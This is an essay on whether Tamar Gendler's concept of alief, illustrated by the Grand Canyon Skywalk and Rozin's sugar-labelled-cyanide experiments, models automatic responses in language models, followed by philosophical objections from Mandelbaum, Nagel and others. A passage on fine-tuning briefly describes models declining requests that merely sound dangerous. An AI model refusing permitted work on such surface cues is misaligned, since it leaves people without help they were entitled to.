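# Alief and Belief as a Model of Automatic Responses in Language Models

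## What alief is, and where a language model's habits come from

An alief is an automatic, associative mental state that a situation triggers, preparing a person to respond in a certain way regardless of what they believe. Some visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, tremble and hang back even though they are certain the glass will hold. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler coined the word for such cases in her 2008 paper *Alief and Belief*.

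Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes behave in a way that looks similar. A model can state a fact correctly and, in the same conversation, give an answer that ignores it, apparently because the request is worded like something common in its training. Whether Gendler's concept fits this behavior depends on what an alief is and how a model acquires habits.

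### Gendler's definition

Gendler provisionally defines a typical alief as a mental state with three kinds of content, representational, affective and behavioral, linked by association into a cluster. Something in the subject's surroundings or thinking activates the whole cluster, with or without the subject's awareness. On the Skywalk, the cluster consists of the look of a cliff, a feeling of fear and a readiness to retreat. Gendler calls such a cluster R-A-B content. She admits that this stretches the word "content" to include a feeling and a readiness to move as well as a representation. A person can alieve danger and still walk on, though the alief makes retreat more likely.

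The "a" in the word stands for associative, automatic and arational. An alief is associative because its parts, such as the look of a cliff and a step backwards, tend to come up together without one logically implying the other. It is automatic because the cue is enough to trigger it. Gendler thinks it is practically impossible to alieve at will, though people can knowingly arrange their surroundings so that an alief arises. For example, someone who sets a watch five minutes fast still feels a jolt of urgency on seeing the dial, despite knowing the actual time.

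A belief gives way when the believer learns that it is false, but an alief may not. Alief is called arational, rather than a case of bad reasoning, because no reasoning produces it. Gendler still thinks it can be criticized. In her view, people who imagine what they disbelieve break no rule, but something is amiss when people alieve what they disbelieve, because their behavior and their thinking no longer cohere.

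Gendler also separates occurrent aliefs, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which some stimulus would activate. A person sitting at home who would shrink from a glass floor already has the dispositional alief, and stepping onto the glass makes it occurrent. Most occurrent aliefs pass unnoticed because they agree with what the person believes. Stepping onto a wooden porch also activates associations, but they favor walking forward, which the person already intended to do. The interesting cases are belief-discordant aliefs, in which the response conflicts with what the person believes at the time.

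One of Gendler's examples involves habit and hardly any fear or disgust. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven and borrowed cash from a friend at a meeting in Baltimore. While telling him that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. The handful of bills had triggered a routine built up over years of handling money. A companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), defines an alief more briefly as, roughly, an "innate or habitual propensity" to respond in a particular way to an apparent stimulus. This definition doesn't mention feeling, and it fits trained habits better than the three-part definition does. Jennifer Nagel's *Gendler on alief* (2011) places such behavior in "a murky zone" between the knee-jerk reflex and deliberate rational action.

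These cases are puzzling because it is clear what the subject believes. Gendler leaves belief undefined but names four marks of it. The subject endorses the claim without hesitation when asked directly, puts her money on it when asked to bet, and reaches it when asked what follows from her other beliefs. Her overall behavior also points to it. Trembling alone would suggest that the visitor doubts the glass, but the visitor's behavior as a whole does not, because nobody with real doubts would step out over a drop of thousands of feet.

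### How a language model gets its habits

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turns an input text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe its training in two stages. In pretraining, the network reads text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and predicts each next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model puts most of the probability on "be" when given "To be or not to". It writes by adding one token to the text, feeding the longer text back in, and predicting again.

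This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further, first on curated examples of prompts and good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and developers adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model trained to predict the raters' preferences, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described the resulting model in 2026 as writing the part of an "Assistant" in a dialogue, something like a character whose traits largely determine how the model behaves.

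Pretraining and fine-tuning both give a model habits. Pretraining favors whatever text usually comes next, so a model tends to continue a famous sentence in the famous way. Fine-tuning favors whatever earned high scores, so if raters rewarded a model for declining dangerous requests, it may also tend to decline requests that merely sound dangerous. Skeptics point out that superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse, and they infer that models match patterns without grasping structure. Millière and Buckner take this brittleness seriously but resist the common inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Experiments are needed to find out what a trained model does.

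*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) comes closest to treating these habits as associations in the psychologist's sense. It starts from a test of what can change an association. One way is extinction, in which the cue keeps appearing without its usual partner. Another is counterconditioning, in which the cue or the response acquires an opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stay in the yard. Argument does not change an association. A person who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will still feel sick at the smell after learning that someone had poisoned that serving.

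Gottlieb and colleagues then describe ways to change a model. More pretraining works like extinction. Suppose a toy model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". Enough ordinary text, in which the two words rarely appear together, will weaken the link. Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning. A model that picked up "that's a stupid question" from internet forums stops writing it once raters mark it down. Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, affect the whole system rather than any particular link.

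Models seem to respond to reasons only in conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that nothing a user types there can become a belief for the model to reason from, because a standing belief would have to be stored in the weights, which stay fixed during a chat. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

This conclusion is too strong for the comparison with alief, because a mind made only of associations would have plenty of aliefs but no beliefs for them to contradict. The argument is also weakest in its step about conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that a model appears to be learning, and not in an obviously associative way, when it is told that 1 goes to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7, and then gives 9 for 4. They discount this because no weight has changed. But someone who allows that a belief might last only as long as a conversation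 can interpret the same behavior as a response to reasons. Either way, they are right that telling a model something changes the text it is working on, while training changes the weights that produce its habits.

### Chain of thought and probes

The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is one of two kinds of evidence about what a model "knows" beyond its final answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) treats it as a way of breaking a problem into steps. The steps can help because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results. Earlier models reproduced many of the mistakes people make when they answer too fast, but models that reason first appear less vulnerable to them, according to the review of that research in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility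 in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). A chain of thought is still text the model produced, so it counts as avowal, the model's counterpart to what a person sincerely states.

The other kind of evidence comes from a model's activations, the patterns of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text, rather than from what the model writes. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from these activations. To find out whether the activations contain the information that a sentence has a plural subject, for example, they collect activations from many sentences whose grammar they know, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, Millière and Buckner explain, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output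 changes to match.

Probes can also pick up something that merely correlates with truth. This evidently happened in experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann, cited by Millière and Buckner, in which probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. But *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that large models' activations track truth well, and that pushing those activations in the direction a probe has found reliably changes what the models do next.

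### The comparison and its tests

The proposal to test is that a language model's trained response to a cue relates to what the model avows in the way that trembling on the Skywalk relates to the belief that the glass will hold. The proposal does not fit Gendler's definition literally, because she describes an alief as a state in the brain of a conscious subject, produced by the experiences of that subject or its genetic ancestors. A language model has no brain or genetic ancestors, and its consciousness is at best disputed. The proposal therefore has to concern the role an alief plays, in which a cue activates learned associations that ready a response, and the response comes whether or not it fits what the subject holds true. Avowal also covers only the first of the four marks of belief. Researchers can look for the others by asking a model to draw consequences from the fact it has stated,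 or by observing its behavior across many different prompts.

People who work on AI safety already use the word, though they apply it differently. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, define an alief as a belief-like attitude, behavior or expectation that can coexist with a contradictory belief, and give the example of a viewer frightened by a film monster. They explain the word as a pun on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, associative System 1 (the source of "A-liefs") and a slow, rule-based System 2 (the source of "B-liefs"). Gendler herself explains the word by the three adjectives, though she suggests that many of the errors psychologists have studied under dual-process theory are decisions based on alief.

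It is safer to define alief without relying on dual-process theory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts an objection from Keren and Schul that the supposed features of System 1 do not always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. According to the Alignment Forum entry, alief makes sense even without the theory. A post called *aliefs and the magnanimous error* uses the word in a discussion of how people understand their own decisions.

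Writers who have connected alief with chatbots have attributed the aliefs to users. Louie Lang's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship* (2025) applies the word to people who grieved when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many of them said they knew the old model was not conscious, but on Lang's account they alieved that it was. No published paper appears to have applied the word to the models themselves. Gottlieb and colleagues come closest, but they neither use it nor discuss Gendler.

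Five questions settle how well a given piece of model behavior fits.

1. What is the cue? It should be a surface feature, such as a stock phrase or an alarming word, that an experimenter can remove while leaving the substance of the request alone. If the response survives the removal, something else is producing it.

2. What does the model avow? A model that answers wrongly and also states the relevant fact wrongly has made an ordinary mistake. Discordance requires a correct avowal for the response to contradict.

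3. Does the response follow the cue or the content? The way to find out is to vary one and hold the other still. Gendler notes that aliefs can attach to an expression and not to what it means: "13" may unsettle a person with a dread of the number thirteen when "7 + 6" does not.

4. Does the response persist when the model states the correct fact? Gendler was saying that she had no wallet while she hunted for it, so she had not forgotten. If a model corrects itself as soon as it has written the fact down, the error looks more like a lapse of attention.

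5. What removes it, being told or being retrained? People do get used to glass floors, but on Gendler's account they get there by forming new associations, and the old alief does not simply drop away because they know better or because the stakes are high. In a model the two remedies are easier to separate than in a person. An instruction in the prompt may suppress a habit for one conversation, and the next conversation begins from the same weights, with the habit still in them.

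## The glass skywalk and the sugar labelled poison

Gendler's case for alief starts from ordinary situations in which a person starts to act against what they know. The Grand Canyon Skywalk, which opened in March 2007, is a horseshoe-shaped walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors look down through five layers of glass at the cracked rock of the rim and then the drop. *Alief and Belief* quotes a New York Times reporter who watched one woman hold the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move toward the transparent center. Others walked out to the middle and bought a souvenir photograph captioned "I did it!!!"

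The people who reached the middle are better evidence than the woman at the side, who may have had some real doubt that the floor was safe. Gendler puts their alief into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

Gendler takes the example of the horror film viewer from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Charles is watching a film about a terrible green slime. When the slime turns toward the camera and speeds up, he shrieks and clutches his chair, though he knows the slime is not real and stays in his seat.

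The other two cases, the fast watch and the search for the missing wallet, come from Gendler's own life. She describes the alief behind the search as "Bunch of money. Needs to go into a safe place", followed by the routine of reaching for the wallet. The search involves almost no feeling, which matters for whether a language model could have anything comparable.

### Fudge, darts and sugar

One of these cases is invented and the others are anecdotes, so for controlled evidence Gendler turns to the psychologist Paul Rozin, who tested whether educated Americans act on two principles that anthropologists had found in traditional magic. According to the law of contagion, brief contact permanently passes properties from one thing to another. According to the law of similarity, an image shares the nature of what it resembles, so harming a picture harms the person in it. Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff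 (1986) reported evidence for these laws in all 50 subjects in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*. To test contagion, they briefly put a sterilized dead cockroach into a glass of juice, and subjects no longer wanted to drink it.

The tests of similarity resemble the Skywalk more closely, because the subjects could see exactly what was in front of them. In one, each subject ate a square piece of good chocolate fudge. The experimenter then brought out two more pieces and made clear that they came from the same source. One was shaped like a disc and the other like realistic dog feces, and most subjects preferred the disc. Many were also far less willing to hold rubber "vomit" in their mouths than a clean new rubber sink stopper.

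In another test, subjects threw darts at photographs of faces, aiming between the eyes. Carol Nemeroff and Rozin, in their chapter of *Imagining the Impossible* (Rosengren, Johnson and Harris, 2000), report that people were less accurate when the face belonged to someone good or liked, such as John F. Kennedy, than to someone evil or disliked, such as Hitler. Gendler instead describes a comparison with neutral faces. The discrepancy matters a little, because if the comparison was with disliked faces, some of the gap in accuracy may have come from eagerness to hit them.

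In the best-known experiment, subjects watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial box into two clean, empty bottles. They then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which to label as sodium cyanide, a poison. The experimenter stirred powder from each bottle into a separate glass of water and asked how willing they were to take a sip. Many were reluctant to drink from the glass that matched the cyanide label, although they had attached that label themselves. They admitted that the feeling had no basis, since they knew both bottles held only sugar.

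*Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007), a later questionnaire study, shows how common such reactions are. It asked students at the University of Pennsylvania and people called for jury duty in Philadelphia to imagine wearing a new sweater for three hours, alone in their room. In one version, the label inside the neck had the words "convicted murderer" on it. Across three rounds of the survey, between 67 and 76 percent of those who rated the sweater's pleasantness rated it lower than an identical sweater without the words. When they imagined that a murderer had worn the sweater for a day before it was washed, the figure was between 77 and 83 percent.

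King, Burton and colleagues (2007) measured the similarity effect by how much difficulty people had throwing darts at a picture of a baby. In *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?*, on the website Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer calls the experimental literature solid and says that many others have replicated the effects, but he considers it an open question whether they show magical thinking at all. Gendler doesn't need to settle that question, because her argument requires only a response that conflicts with what the subject believes.

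The fudge experiment has a more specific problem. Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007), in *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, showed 105 people photographs of edible things, inedible things such as a jumper, disgusting things, and mixed cases such as chocolate shaped like feces. When people considered the objects as possible food, they found the inedible ones much more disgusting than the mixed ones. Subjects may therefore have balked at the fudge because it was such an unexpected thing to eat, rather than because it called feces to mind. But they knew it was the same fudge they had just eaten, so their response could still be an alief with different content. The objection doesn't apply to the sugar experiment, because both glasses held the same familiar drink.

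### Ruling out other explanations

In all these cases, the subject states the truth without hesitation, but some of her behavior doesn't fit it. Gendler goes through the usual explanations and argues that none of them accounts for this mismatch. Anyone who claims that a language model has something like an alief has to rule out much the same explanations.

People sometimes act against their beliefs to deceive, as when a poker player with a winning hand pretends to be worried. But Charles isn't trying to fool the filmmaker, and Rozin's subjects weren't trying to mislead the experimenters.

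Self-deception does not require an audience. Gendler's example is a parent who believes that her child has committed a terrible crime but somehow brings herself to see the situation as if the child were innocent. She resists stating what she really believes, whereas a Skywalk visitor readily says that the glass is safe. Her behavior also comes from something close to a deliberate effort to misrepresent the facts, while the visitor's trembling does not.

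Doubt is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because doubtful people do hesitate. Someone who thinks it won't rain may still hesitate before leaving the umbrella at home. But a person who takes a small risk is relieved when nothing goes wrong. Charles isn't relieved that the slime stayed on the screen, and the dart throwers aren't relieved to find their friends unhurt.

Forgetting does not seem to explain the wallet search, since Gendler was talking about the missing wallet at the time. She says Rozin's subjects hesitate to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan even while attending to the thought that it is completely sterile. She allows that forgetting may play some part but denies that it is the full explanation. A visitor who had truly forgotten that the Skywalk's floor was solid would react much more strongly than by hesitating.

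Gendler also considers whether the subjects half-believe. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses "in-between belief" for cases where it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't, as when she is gradually forgetting it, hasn't thought it through, or varies with context and mood. Gendler rejects this explanation in a footnote but doesn't argue against it there, so her reasons have to come from earlier in her argument. Her subjects have thought the matter through and give the same confident answer even while they hesitate.

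Gendler discusses the philosopher H. H. Price's idea of "half-belief" at more length. Price's example is a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. Price says a half-belief is something a person throws off when circumstances change. Gendler grants that this may be true of the man with the ladder, but doubts that it is true of people on glass floors. She imagines that the only way to the station is a glass bridge over a chasm 1,000 feet deep, and thinks she would hesitate even at the risk of missing the train. If her child were in danger on the far side, she would cross but still shudder, because the high stakes would change what she did without removing the response.

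Rozin and colleagues' sweater survey gives some support to each side. Instead of rating the sweater, some respondents said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it. Only 31 to 45 percent would pay anything to avoid the one labelled "convicted murderer". Some students answered both ways, two months apart, giving 64 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs only one answer showed any magical effect, and in 19 of those it was the rating. Many people seem to drop the reaction when money is involved, much as Price's man ignores the ladder.

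But a substantial minority still said they would pay, and refusing to pay doesn't prove the discomfort has gone. A person can dislike wearing a sweater but not enough to pay a dollar to avoid it. The payments were also imaginary. The drop even supports Gendler in one respect, because she counts betting among the marks of belief. If the respondents believe the sweater is harmless, questions about money should bring their answers closer to that belief, as they did.

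### The label that read "not poison"

Imagination is still a possible explanation. Charles might be imagining that the slime is coming for him, and Rozin's subjects might be imagining cyanide in a bottle that they believe contains sugar. Gendler's answer uses the idea of accepting a proposition, which she takes from the philosopher David Velleman. To accept a proposition is to regard it as true in some way. A believer regards it as true of the real world, while someone who imagines or supposes it regards it as true within a story or for the sake of argument. The first sugar experiment can't rule out imagination, since reading "sodium cyanide" on a label may lead people to imagine that the bottle contains it.

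Rozin, Markwith and Ross changed the label in a follow-up, reported in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (1990). In front of the subject, the experimenter opened a container of Domino sugar, poured some into each of two brown bottles and said both contained sugar. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". Subjects again chose which label went on which bottle. The experimenter then half-filled two cups with unsweetened red Kool-Aid and sweetened one from each bottle, using a new spoon for each.

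The subjects were still reluctant to drink from the cup sweetened from the "not poison" bottle, though somewhat less so than in the earlier study. They did not believe that the bottle held cyanide, and they weren't asked to imagine that it did, since it was labelled as not containing any. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off the association with danger and avoidance even though the subjects accepted, in fact and in imagination, that there was no cyanide, so alief doesn't require acceptance.

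Someone could reply that the subject first imagines poison and then cancels the image. Gendler answers that an image the subject has already given up would not explain why she hesitates now. She also does not think that imagining something's absence brings it back. She tells a joke in which Jean-Paul Sartre orders coffee with no cream, and the waitress returns to say they are out of cream and asks if he would like it with no milk instead.

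Gendler's more general reason is that a word can start a chain of associations whatever attitude a person takes to the sentence containing it. Two phrases a person knows to be equivalent, such as "13" and "7 + 6", can therefore set off different aliefs. "Not poison" and "safe to consume" pick out the same substances, but only the first contains an alarming word. Gendler calls alief "hyperopaque" for this reason, and she thinks advertisers and political strategists exploit this. A shopper who knows that a $9.99 scarf costs nearly ten dollars still reacts as if it cost nine, and a voter who favors redistributing wealth across generations may still recoil from a "death tax".

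The strength of the experiment's evidence depends partly on the size of the effect. The word "not" evidently made some difference, so the result doesn't show that automatic responses ignore negation altogether. Nemeroff and Rozin suggest that they do when they mention Sigmund Freud's claim that the unconscious does not process negatives. The setting may matter as well. *Affective reactions and context-dependent processing of negations* (Rubaltelli and Slovic, 2008) reports three experiments in which context affected how people processed a negated description and how they felt about it. Rozin's subjects saw the "not poison" bottle next to one marked as table sugar. Since the two drinks were otherwise alike, even a faint dislike of one label could decide the choice.

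Another possible explanation is that the label made people suspicious, because nobody normally announces that a bottle of sugar isn't poison. The design makes this somewhat less likely, since the subjects saw where the sugar came from and attached the labels themselves. Philosophers who deny that alief is a separate state have their own explanations of the cyanide bottle. The method carries over to language models regardless, because an experimenter can put an alarming word in a prompt and negate it in the same sentence.

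### Competing routines

Gendler explains the mismatch as a competition between movements the body has prepared. On a wooden porch, the sight of the boards prepares only the steps a walker already intends to take, so nothing competes with them. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop prepares the muscle contractions for stopping and drawing back, while a conflict between the walker's eyes and her sense of balance makes her dizzy. These responses compete with the movements prepared by her intention to walk forward.

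Gendler cites the psychologist William James, who held that merely thinking of a movement begins to produce it unless an opposing idea holds it back. An alief likewise only prepares a person to move, which helps explain why the effects are so often partial. Visitors hesitate and then go on, and dart throwers still throw, but less accurately. Nagel suggests that the parts of an alief also occur in a definite order, with the sight of the drop producing anxiety, which then adds to the hesitation.

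Gendler extends the account to priming experiments, in which a word or image influences people's later behavior without their noticing. In one, subjects who had made sentences from words associated with old age then walked more slowly to the elevator. Gendler considered the basic phenomenon established beyond reasonable doubt, but some of the findings she cites have not held up. *Priming of Social Distance* reports a failure to replicate work by Lawrence Williams and John Bargh in which plotting two points far apart or close together on a graph seemed to affect people's estimates of the calories in foods such as french fries. Even apart from replication, the priming studies were weaker evidence for belief-discordant alief, because the slow walkers had not stated any belief that their slowness contradicted, whereas the subjects with the sugar bottles knew what they were drinking.

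### Changing an alief

In a passage of *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* that Nagel quotes, Gendler explains why learning a fact may not remove an alief. Aliefs respond to how things seem or usually are, so they don't adjust when appearances mislead. A visitor who studies the Skywalk's engineering has better reasons to believe the glass is safe, but still sees the same view through the floor.

A person can avoid the cue. Gendler suspects she could cross the imaginary bridge to the station only with her eyes closed, which would suspend the alief while she couldn't see the drop. Someone with strong self-control may also overrule the impulse each time it comes. Changing the alief itself takes practice in doing what it discourages.

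Gendler connects this with Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building, and that the habits people form from childhood make "all the difference". On her reading, living well means bringing one's habits into line with one's considered beliefs. She thinks belief is still important in regulating behavior overall, but plays a much smaller part in managing it from moment to moment than philosophers have tended to assume.

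She supports the claim about practice only with a footnote on people who get used to acting against an alief, and with Aristotle and James. Research on disgust offers some independent evidence. In *Divergent strategies in faeces avoidance between two cercopithecoid primates*, mandrills and a second species of monkey became less averse to apparently contaminated food over repeated trials. According to the same study, medical students report less disgust after a few months of dissecting cadavers.

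The monkeys are an imperfect test because they could touch the replica feces and smell their fingers, and some may have learned this way that the replicas were harmless. Gendler says that learning a fact like this is not enough. The medical students are closer to her case because they presumably knew from their first day that the bodies couldn't hurt them, although the only evidence is their own reports.

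Belief can still change an alief indirectly, by giving a person a reason to practice. A visitor who is convinced that the glass will hold can decide to keep walking on it until the fear fades.

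## Is alief a separate mental state? Objections and replies

Gendler's critics mostly accept that people behave as she describes, but they doubt that the behavior calls for a new kind of mental state. In *Against Alief* (2012), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum distinguishes a robust version of her claim, in which alief is a kind of state that psychology had overlooked, from a deflated version, in which "alief" is only a convenient name for states that everyone already recognizes. If only the deflated version is right, describing the Skywalk visitor as alieving danger is harmless, but it adds nothing to an explanation that already mentions her fear and her impulse to retreat.

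### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Gendler leaves open what kind of content the representational part of an alief has, and Mandelbaum bases his objection on that gap. Propositional content can be true or false, like the thought that a bottle contains cyanide, and a person can reason from it. Associative content is a series of ideas with no grammar connecting them, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Each idea brings up the next, but the series is neither true nor false, and nothing follows from it. Mandelbaum argues that the concept of alief fails either way, because aliefs with propositional content would be no different from beliefs, and aliefs with only associative content could not explain the behavior that led Gendler to propose them.

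To defend the claim about propositional content, he looks through Gendler's definition of alief for a feature that beliefs lack. Beliefs can also come with a feeling and an impulse to act, since a person who believes there is a tiger in her bed feels afraid and gets ready to run. Beliefs can be unconscious, and sights and bodily sensations can activate them. A person also still holds her beliefs while thinking about something else.

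Even thinking of a single concept prepares people to act. Someone who has just thought of penguins is quicker to say "penguin", quicker to spot a penguin and more likely to mistake another animal for one. She may do none of these things, but Gendler likewise says that an alief prepares a person for a movement she may not make.

Mandelbaum argues that feeling doesn't set alief apart from belief, even though the thought of a penguin leaves many people cold. He cites research from Mike Tarr's psychology laboratory, which suggests that every concept carries a slight positive or negative feeling, or "microvalence", often too faint to notice. According to Tarr and his colleagues, faint differences in feeling let someone quickly choose a coffee mug in the morning without ranking all the mugs in the cupboard. If all concepts carry such feelings, then so do the beliefs that people form from them.

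Mandelbaum concedes that the evidence for microvalences was still scant. Even if they exist, they don't explain why a visitor trembles on the Skywalk. Her belief that the glass is safe may carry some faint feeling, but not the fear that makes her tremble, so something else must be producing that fear. Mandelbaum suspects that in cases like these the cause is an ordinary belief, unconscious and acquired without reasoning, which contradicts the one the person avows. Rozin's subjects would then believe both that the bottle contains sugar and that it contains cyanide. Gendler introduced alief partly to avoid attributing contradictory beliefs to people in such cases.

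### Why avoid the bottle and not the window?

Mandelbaum asks why, if the content is instead purely associative, a subject who thinks "cyanide, dangerous, avoid" would avoid the bottle and not the window. Something has to attach the danger to the bottle. He calls this the problem of binding and argues that a series of separate ideas can't solve it.

He compares the sugar experiment with a study by Lawrence Williams and John Bargh, in which people holding a warm cup of coffee seemed to act friendlier in general. Rozin's subjects, in contrast, were wary only of one drink. Another finding by Williams and Bargh failed to replicate, so the coffee study is more useful as an illustration of how an association would spread than as evidence that such associations occur.

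Adding an image of the bottle to the series wouldn't help, because it would be just one more idea. Mandelbaum compares a person who has the single thought "sexy wildebeest" with one who thinks "sexy" and then "wildebeest". The first has an unusual attraction, which helps predict how he will act around wildebeests. The second is merely daydreaming, and we can infer little about what he will do. Since Rozin's subjects predictably avoided one particular drink, Mandelbaum concludes that their thought must have been joined together like the first person's, in something like "that is dangerous cyanide".

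The argument shows that something must connect the reaction to the bottle, but it is less clear that only a sentence-like thought can do this. The subjects were looking at the bottles and glasses as they hesitated, so perception had already picked out an object for them to be wary of. Gendler's definition allows for this because it includes activation by features of the surroundings. Mandelbaum could reply that seeing a bottle is different from taking it to be dangerous, and that only the latter explains the hesitation. The dispute is then about whether a creature can be afraid of a particular thing without having a thought about it that is true or false.

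### The washed bandana

Mandelbaum also argues that people draw conclusions from the supposed contents of their aliefs, which they couldn't do if those contents were only associations. He imagines asking a subject in the sugar experiment whether other people would drink from the bottle labelled as cyanide. She would probably predict that they would rather not. Her stated beliefs don't seem to support this prediction, since she believes that both bottles contain sugar and that the other subjects know this. Mandelbaum infers that she is reasoning from a hidden premise that the bottle contains poison.

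A simpler explanation is that she believes people are squeamish about the word "cyanide". Mandelbaum assumes that she would expect others to be mostly rational, but she has just felt the reluctance herself. He points out that in other prediction experiments the predictors had not taken part, so they could not have generalized from their own reactions. They could still have imagined making the choice, and Mandelbaum turns to a different case to avoid this reply.

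That case comes from a study of celebrity possessions by Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011). A devoted fan of George Clooney will pay a lot for a bandana he has worn, but far less after learning that someone has washed it. On Mandelbaum's interpretation, the fan unconsciously reasons that the cloth holds some trace of Clooney, that washing removes such traces, and that the trace is therefore gone. A simple association doesn't predict the loss of value, because people don't dislike clean laundry enough to cancel out their fondness for Clooney. The fan's avowed beliefs don't explain it either, since hardly anyone claims that a bandana contains an essence that washes out.

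This is better evidence than the imagined prediction because it shows a reaction changing in response to a fact whose relevance the person has to work out. But washing doesn't always have this effect. In the sweater survey by Rozin and colleagues, most respondents still disliked the murderer's sweater even though it had been washed. Gendler's examples in *Alief and Belief* include people who hesitate to wear a laundered shirt that belonged to someone they dislike. If these people were reasoning as Mandelbaum's fan does, the washing should have reassured them.

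The findings are not strictly comparable, since one concerns what people would pay and the other how pleasant they expect a sweater to feel. The bandana result may also have an associative explanation. Gendler allows thoughts as well as sights to activate an alief, and a fan who hears about the laundry may picture a clean folded cloth instead of Clooney wearing it. That change of cue would weaken the reaction without any reasoning about traces.

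### Whether the parts make a whole

Even if aliefs exist as clusters of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, the cluster might be no more than its parts. Mandelbaum borrows a test from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a real kind is a class whose members share many scientifically interesting properties beyond those that define the class. By this test, alief needs to explain something its parts do not. Mandelbaum finds no such thing in Gendler's examples. On the Skywalk, the feeling explains why the visitor is afraid, and the readied movement explains why she draws back.

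Gendler anticipates this kind of worry in a footnote to *Alief and Belief*. She replies that needing three terms to describe a state doesn't show that it is a mixture of three states. She suggests that the cluster may even be more basic, and that belief, desire and imagination might develop from patterns like an infant's "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink". On this view, the infant has a single response, which adults later divide into representing the mother, feeling comforted and deciding to drink.

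The reply shows that alief could be a unified state, but gives no evidence that it is one. In *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, Tyler Doggett borrows an image from Leibniz to ask, in effect, whether an alief is a single thing, like a sheep, or a collection, like a flock. Everyone can agree that when Gendler's friend handed her the cash, Gendler registered the money, felt a need to keep it safe and began reaching for her wallet. Doggett asks whether anything unites these responses beyond the fact that they usually occur together, and what that unity explains.

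Nagel is more sympathetic to the idea of a bundle. People may acquire clusters of responses much as shoppers buy things in packages, including items they would not have chosen separately. If human behavior naturally comes in such clusters, a term for them is useful even though their parts cause the behavior. She adds that the term could also be justified if the parts combine in some distinctive way. She finds two candidates in Gendler's account. Unlike a belief, the representation in an alief doesn't have to be accurate, and it can lead to action without a desire.

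The claim that alief produces responses without desire is open to question. Belief normally leads to action only together with a desire, so a person who believes there is food in a basket looks inside only if she wants to eat. The Skywalk visitor wants to walk forward but trembles anyway, so the trembling doesn't seem to come from a desire. But Nagel suggests that a defender of the usual picture could attribute it to an unusually inflexible desire, such as the desire for self-preservation. Such desires hardly vary, so it is difficult to observe how people respond without them. Animals raise the same problem, because they look for food when hungry and ignore it when full. If animals have aliefs but no beliefs, as Gendler's account seems to imply, then either hunger changes their aliefs or aliefs also need desires to produce action.

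Spider phobia, another of Nagel's examples, casts doubt on whether the strength of an alief explains how people behave. Phobic people may reject a treat because a spider has touched its sealed wrapper, although they are as likely as anyone else to call the fear irrational. De Jong and colleagues found no significant difference between phobic and nonphobic people on several tests of automatic association, and concluded that nonphobic people were able to override a negative reaction that both groups had. Everyone may therefore have much the same alief about spiders, in which case most of the difference in behavior depends on self-control.

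### Doing without alief

Several philosophers think that familiar mental states explain Gendler's cases well enough. Jack Kwong's *Resisting Aliefs* (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully account for many of them. Kengo Miyazono's *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* cites a 2012 paper by Currie and Ichino among the main objections to alief. Currie and Ichino draw on a wider range of states, including imagination and perception, and see no reason to expect a single explanation. For example, Charles's shriek in the cinema may come partly from imagination, while the Skywalk visitor's dizziness comes largely from what she sees.

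Miyazono discusses two objections to alief. The hodgepodge objection is that alief is a jumble of familiar states, and the disunity objection is that Gendler's cases are too varied for one explanation. Vertigo and automatic racial associations, for instance, are unlikely to have the same psychological cause. The disunity objection is harder to answer, because showing that the fear, the sight of the drop and the impulse to retreat form a genuine unit on the Skywalk would do little to explain why people mark down essays by Black students.

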